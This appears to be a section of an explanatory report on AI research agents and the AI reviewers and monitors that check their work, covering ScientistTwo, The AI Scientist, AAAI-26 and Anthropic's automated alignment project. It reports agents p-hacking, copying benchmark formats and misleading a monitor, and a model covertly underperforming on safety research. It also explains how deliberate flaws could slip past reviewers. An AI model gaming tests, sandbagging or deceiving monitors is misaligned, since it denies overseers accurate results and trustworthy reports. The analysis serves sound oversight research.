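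The study covered only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and had their own preferred approach to each question. Some of the researchers who ran the study are known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they acknowledge that this could have affected their choices. The agents had to submit a paper, so they could not report that the project had failed. Because both papers were poor, the study can't show whether the AI reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper, as GPT-5.4 did in *SoundnessBench* with the strict prompt.

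### The same question with GPT-5.6 Sol

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, in case the software around Opus 4.8 had held it back. Whenever the agent stopped early, another Sol model reviewed the PDF and sent back criticisms. The Sol agent found and used a real dataset with shifts over time or place, while the Opus agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. The Sol agent also recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result honestly.

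The agent's experiments were again too small, though, and its reviewer kept rejecting the drafts. This time money was part of the problem. The agent spent most of the $3,000 in just over two days, mainly on trying out hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began writing. By then it couldn't afford to run a new experiment if the reviewer asked for one. The Opus agents could have afforded new experiments but didn't run them.

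### A system that runs the experiments reviewers ask for

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google research agent that revises its papers in response to AI reviews. The agent starts from a published method and tries to beat it. An AI reviewer called ScholarPeer scores each draft from 1 to 10. If the score is below 8, the agent plans and runs experiments to answer the criticisms, then adds the results to the paper.

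ScientistTwo beat the published method on 86 of 107 problems. For the 49 successful papers that built on work from ICML 2026, Nam and colleagues recorded how the verdicts changed with each round of review. They also had the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which was not part of the system, judge the same papers.

| Rounds of review and new experiments | Accepted by ScholarPeer | Accepted by the Stanford reviewer |
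|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 of 49 | 24 of 49 |
| 1 | 39 of 49 | 36 of 49 |
| 2 | 46 of 49 | 34 of 49 |

After one round of review and revision, both reviewers accepted more of the papers. After another round, ScholarPeer accepted seven more papers and the Stanford reviewer accepted two fewer. A change of two papers could be chance, but the pattern suggests that the later revisions mostly tailored the papers to ScholarPeer. In the first round, the system both ran new experiments and rewrote the text, so the improvement could have come from either or both. An ablation that revised only the text would show how much the experiments contributed.

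Neither reviewer's verdict shows that the comparisons are fair. ScientistTwo keeps adjusting its new method until it beats the published result or runs out of attempts, but it does not adjust the published method in the same way. That method's developers had presumably tuned it already, so the imbalance may be small. The system also chooses its best idea by results on the full benchmark, which is data leakage if those are test results. The average improvement was 25.2%, but this counts only the 86 successes, and the median was 7.7%.

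Some flaws get fixed reliably. When Nam and colleagues audited 49 papers, the described method didn't match the code in 11 of them. After they added an agent to correct such mismatches, the audit found none. Another agent removed all 19 invented references. These flaws are relatively easy to fix because the code or the literature shows what the paper should say. Rerunning the code during the audit also reproduced every reported score, but it would do the same for a confounded experiment.

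One of ScientistTwo's rules could prevent a repair. The system may revise its method after the final review, but it keeps the revision only if the results improve. If a revision removed a leak and the score fell as a result, the system would go back to the leaky version.

Nam and colleagues rely mainly on AI reviews as evidence that these 86 papers are good, so a flaw that AI reviewers tend to miss could go unnoticed in many of them.

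### What The AI Scientist's reviewer measures

The AI Scientist has had a built-in reviewer since its earliest version. *The AI Scientist* (2024) tested that reviewer on 500 papers submitted to ICLR 2022. The correlation between its scores and the average human score was weak (0.18), as was the correlation between two human reviewers (0.14).

In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe a version of the AI reviewer in which the model writes five reviews of a paper, then acts as the conference official who weighs them and decides whether to accept the paper. They tested this reviewer on ICLR papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in the model's training data, and compared it with human reviewers from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment.

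| Reviewer | Accepts a paper that the conference rejected | Rejects a paper that the conference accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist's reviewer | 52% | 17% |
| Human reviewers | 17% | 52% |

Averaged over accepted and rejected papers, the AI reviewer and human reviewers are both 66% accurate, which is why Yamada and colleagues call the AI reviewer comparable to humans. But the two tend to make opposite errors. The AI reviewer accepted about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected, which is a serious weakness in a check on automated research. The human figures come from another conference in another year, so the comparison is only approximate.

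Even perfect agreement with conference decisions would not show that the reviewer can detect confounds. Conferences reject sound papers that seem unoriginal, and they accept some confounded ones. To test whether the reviewer detects confounds, the researchers would have needed papers with known flaws. Yamada and colleagues list incorrect implementations and a lack of methodological rigour among the system's common failures. They also use the reviewer's scores to argue that its papers get better as the underlying models improve. They may be right, but more persuasive writing could raise the scores even if the experiments were no sounder.

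The review also comes after the system has finished the paper, so the paper gets a grade but the agent doesn't go back to the experiment. People judged the system's papers less favorably. The team submitted three of them to an ICLR workshop that accepts 70% of submissions, and one scored high enough to get in. The team itself judged that none of the three met the main conference's standard.

### Making approval a condition

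*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an Anthropic project in which an AI reviewer could stop an experiment. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each idea, the agent wrote a short paper without results and submitted it with the code.

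One AI monitor rejected code that used benchmark data or text from a more powerful model. Another rejected any paper that didn't match its code or left out an important detail. The system scored a method only after it had passed these checks, and any change to the code required new approval. The system also froze the paper before the results came in, so the agent could not rewrite its reasons afterwards. Unlike the agents in the shadow evaluations, these agents could not respond to a rejection by adding a caveat and continuing.

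For each behaviour, the agents tried around 150 methods to raise a model's scores on three to five benchmarks. With that many attempts, the best score is partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents, and on it the top method still beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours.

Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to study further. This meant it was no longer a clean test, and they treated it as a validation set. Their final test was Petri, an automated audit in which one model holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour in another. Models trained with the chosen methods did better on Petri than the untrained models in almost every comparison.

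After each run, AI monitors searched the full record, including the agents' written reasoning, for cheating. Opus 4.8 then reread every suspicious record to confirm the suspicion. The final count of methods that involved cheating was 39 of 1,601 (2.4%). In 26 of the 39, the agent reran the same model hoping for a luckier score, a form of p-hacking. In ten, the agent copied a benchmark's format in its training data, and in eight, it tried to mislead the monitor about a banned plan. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method.

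The monitors caught cheating in 2.4% of methods, but the true rate could be higher. If they caught half of the cheating, the true rate would be about 5%. Planting some cheating in the records would have given an estimate of the share they catch. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor found most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its attempts in its reasoning, but it warns that future models may not.

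A monitor can miss a fault because the rule meant to catch it is too weak. To protect the models' general abilities, Chen and colleagues rejected a method if a model's score on a standard test fell by more than the margin of error. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Every method still passed, because a 200-item test could not confirm a drop of that size. If training had no effect on this ability and the results were independent, all ten scores would fall about one time in a thousand. The results share the same test items and some of the same models, so the true chance is higher, but the pattern is still much stronger evidence than any one result. Chen and colleagues accept that their check rules out only a collapse.

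Chen and colleagues point out a confound in their own comparison of agents with people. They asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven behaviours that the researchers worked on. But the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents could revise theirs for up to two days. They therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. Like the agents in the shadow evaluations, Chen and colleagues responded to a design flaw by adding a caveat, but they also drew a much weaker conclusion.

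### Reviews that nobody has to answer

Conferences give AI reviewers less power than Anthropic's monitors had. At AAAI-26, Biswas and colleagues produced all 22,977 AI reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar each. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations. Authors whose papers reached the second phase could reply to the AI review. The others saw it when they received their rejection.

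The people involved therefore decided whether to act on a criticism. Among reviewers and officials who answered the survey, 56% disagreed that the AI review had changed their evaluation. Among authors, 34% agreed and 38% disagreed that it had raised important points that the human reviewers had missed. In their written comments, respondents most often praised the reviews for turning criticisms into practical suggestions for revision. These answers don't show how many authors ran a new experiment.

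Reviews may have more effect before submission, when authors can still change the paper freely. For example, Google's Paper Assistant Tool prompted new experiments.

### When a flaw is deliberate

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its model GPT-6 Astra had underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as research on making models more capable. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the difference. The news site Transformer had earlier quoted an OpenAI monitoring researcher who was "very worried" that the model was doing this.

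A reviewer's detection rate for accidental flaws may overstate how well it catches deliberate ones. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of one kind of flaw and 30% of another. If an agent makes both kinds equally often by accident, the reviewer catches 60% overall. An agent deliberately getting flaws past the reviewer would favour the second kind, and the rate could fall to 30%. Tests with accidental or planted errors can't rule this out, because nobody chose those errors to get past a particular reviewer.

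Deliberately poor work also doesn't have to contain a false statement. If an agent runs an experiment that is too small and reports no effect, the paper looks the same whether the agent lacked skill or held back. Sending the criticism back to the agent helps only if the agent tries to fix the problem. OpenAI could measure the gap because it compared many matched tasks that differed in their stated purpose, which a reviewer reading one piece of work can't do.

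### Should reviewers score rigour with a checklist?

One way to get more flaws fixed is to make acceptance depend on visible signs of rigour, such as a preregistered plan or a result that replicates. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, objects to having AI reviewers rank or reject papers by signs like these, whose connection with good science is uncertain. She does not object to basic integrity checks, such as looking for fake citations or rerunning the code to see whether it gives the reported numbers.

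If reviewers reward a sign of good research, authors will work on producing it at the expense of qualities that are harder to see. Wrong results can also show that sign. As Hullman points out, a method that wins because of data leakage or a poorly tuned baseline will keep winning when others repeat the experiment. A checklist that gives credit for replication would therefore reward some confounded results.

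Research agents make the problem worse because they can produce signs of rigor with little effort. Nam and colleagues argue that ScientistTwo is more rigorous than an earlier system by pointing out that its paper has 9 figures and 12 tables, while the earlier system's has 4 and 2. The extra experiments may well be useful, but the count doesn't show that any of them is the control the claim needs. AI reviewers can be swayed by such signs. In *Tampered ML*, they sometimes preferred a flawed plan because it was more specific.

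Hullman also thinks that letting a human make the final decision is not enough. Reviewers who lack the time or expertise to check a warning tend to rely on it, and whatever the software highlights shapes how they see the paper.

One argument for using AI reviewers is that people can no longer do the work unaided. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) told groups of coding agents to make useful progress on a topic or field. Within weeks, the agents had produced notes, drafts and proofs that the two researchers expect to spend months reviewing. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. Conferences are under similar pressure. Submissions to AAAI doubled in a year to more than 30,000, and the organisers had to recruit over 28,000 committee members, nearly three times as many as the year before. Human review is also inconsistent. Kirgis and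 colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers, and a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

This is a strong argument for automated help, but it doesn't show that a checklist can identify good experiments. Much of what Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents produced was theoretical. A computer can verify a formal proof step by step, but no program can certify that an experiment has controlled every factor that matters.

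Hullman accepts that the number of submissions may make AI review necessary. She asks the people who build these tools to state what each check is evidence of, which decision it should affect and when it will mislead. For example, a tool might check that both methods in a comparison had the same number of tuning runs. A pass is evidence that extra tuning does not explain the gain, but it misleads if the range of settings suits only one method. This would have happened if Lion and AdamW had been compared using the same weight decay. A fail is a good reason to give the baseline more runs, but not to reject the paper, because the new method may still do better.
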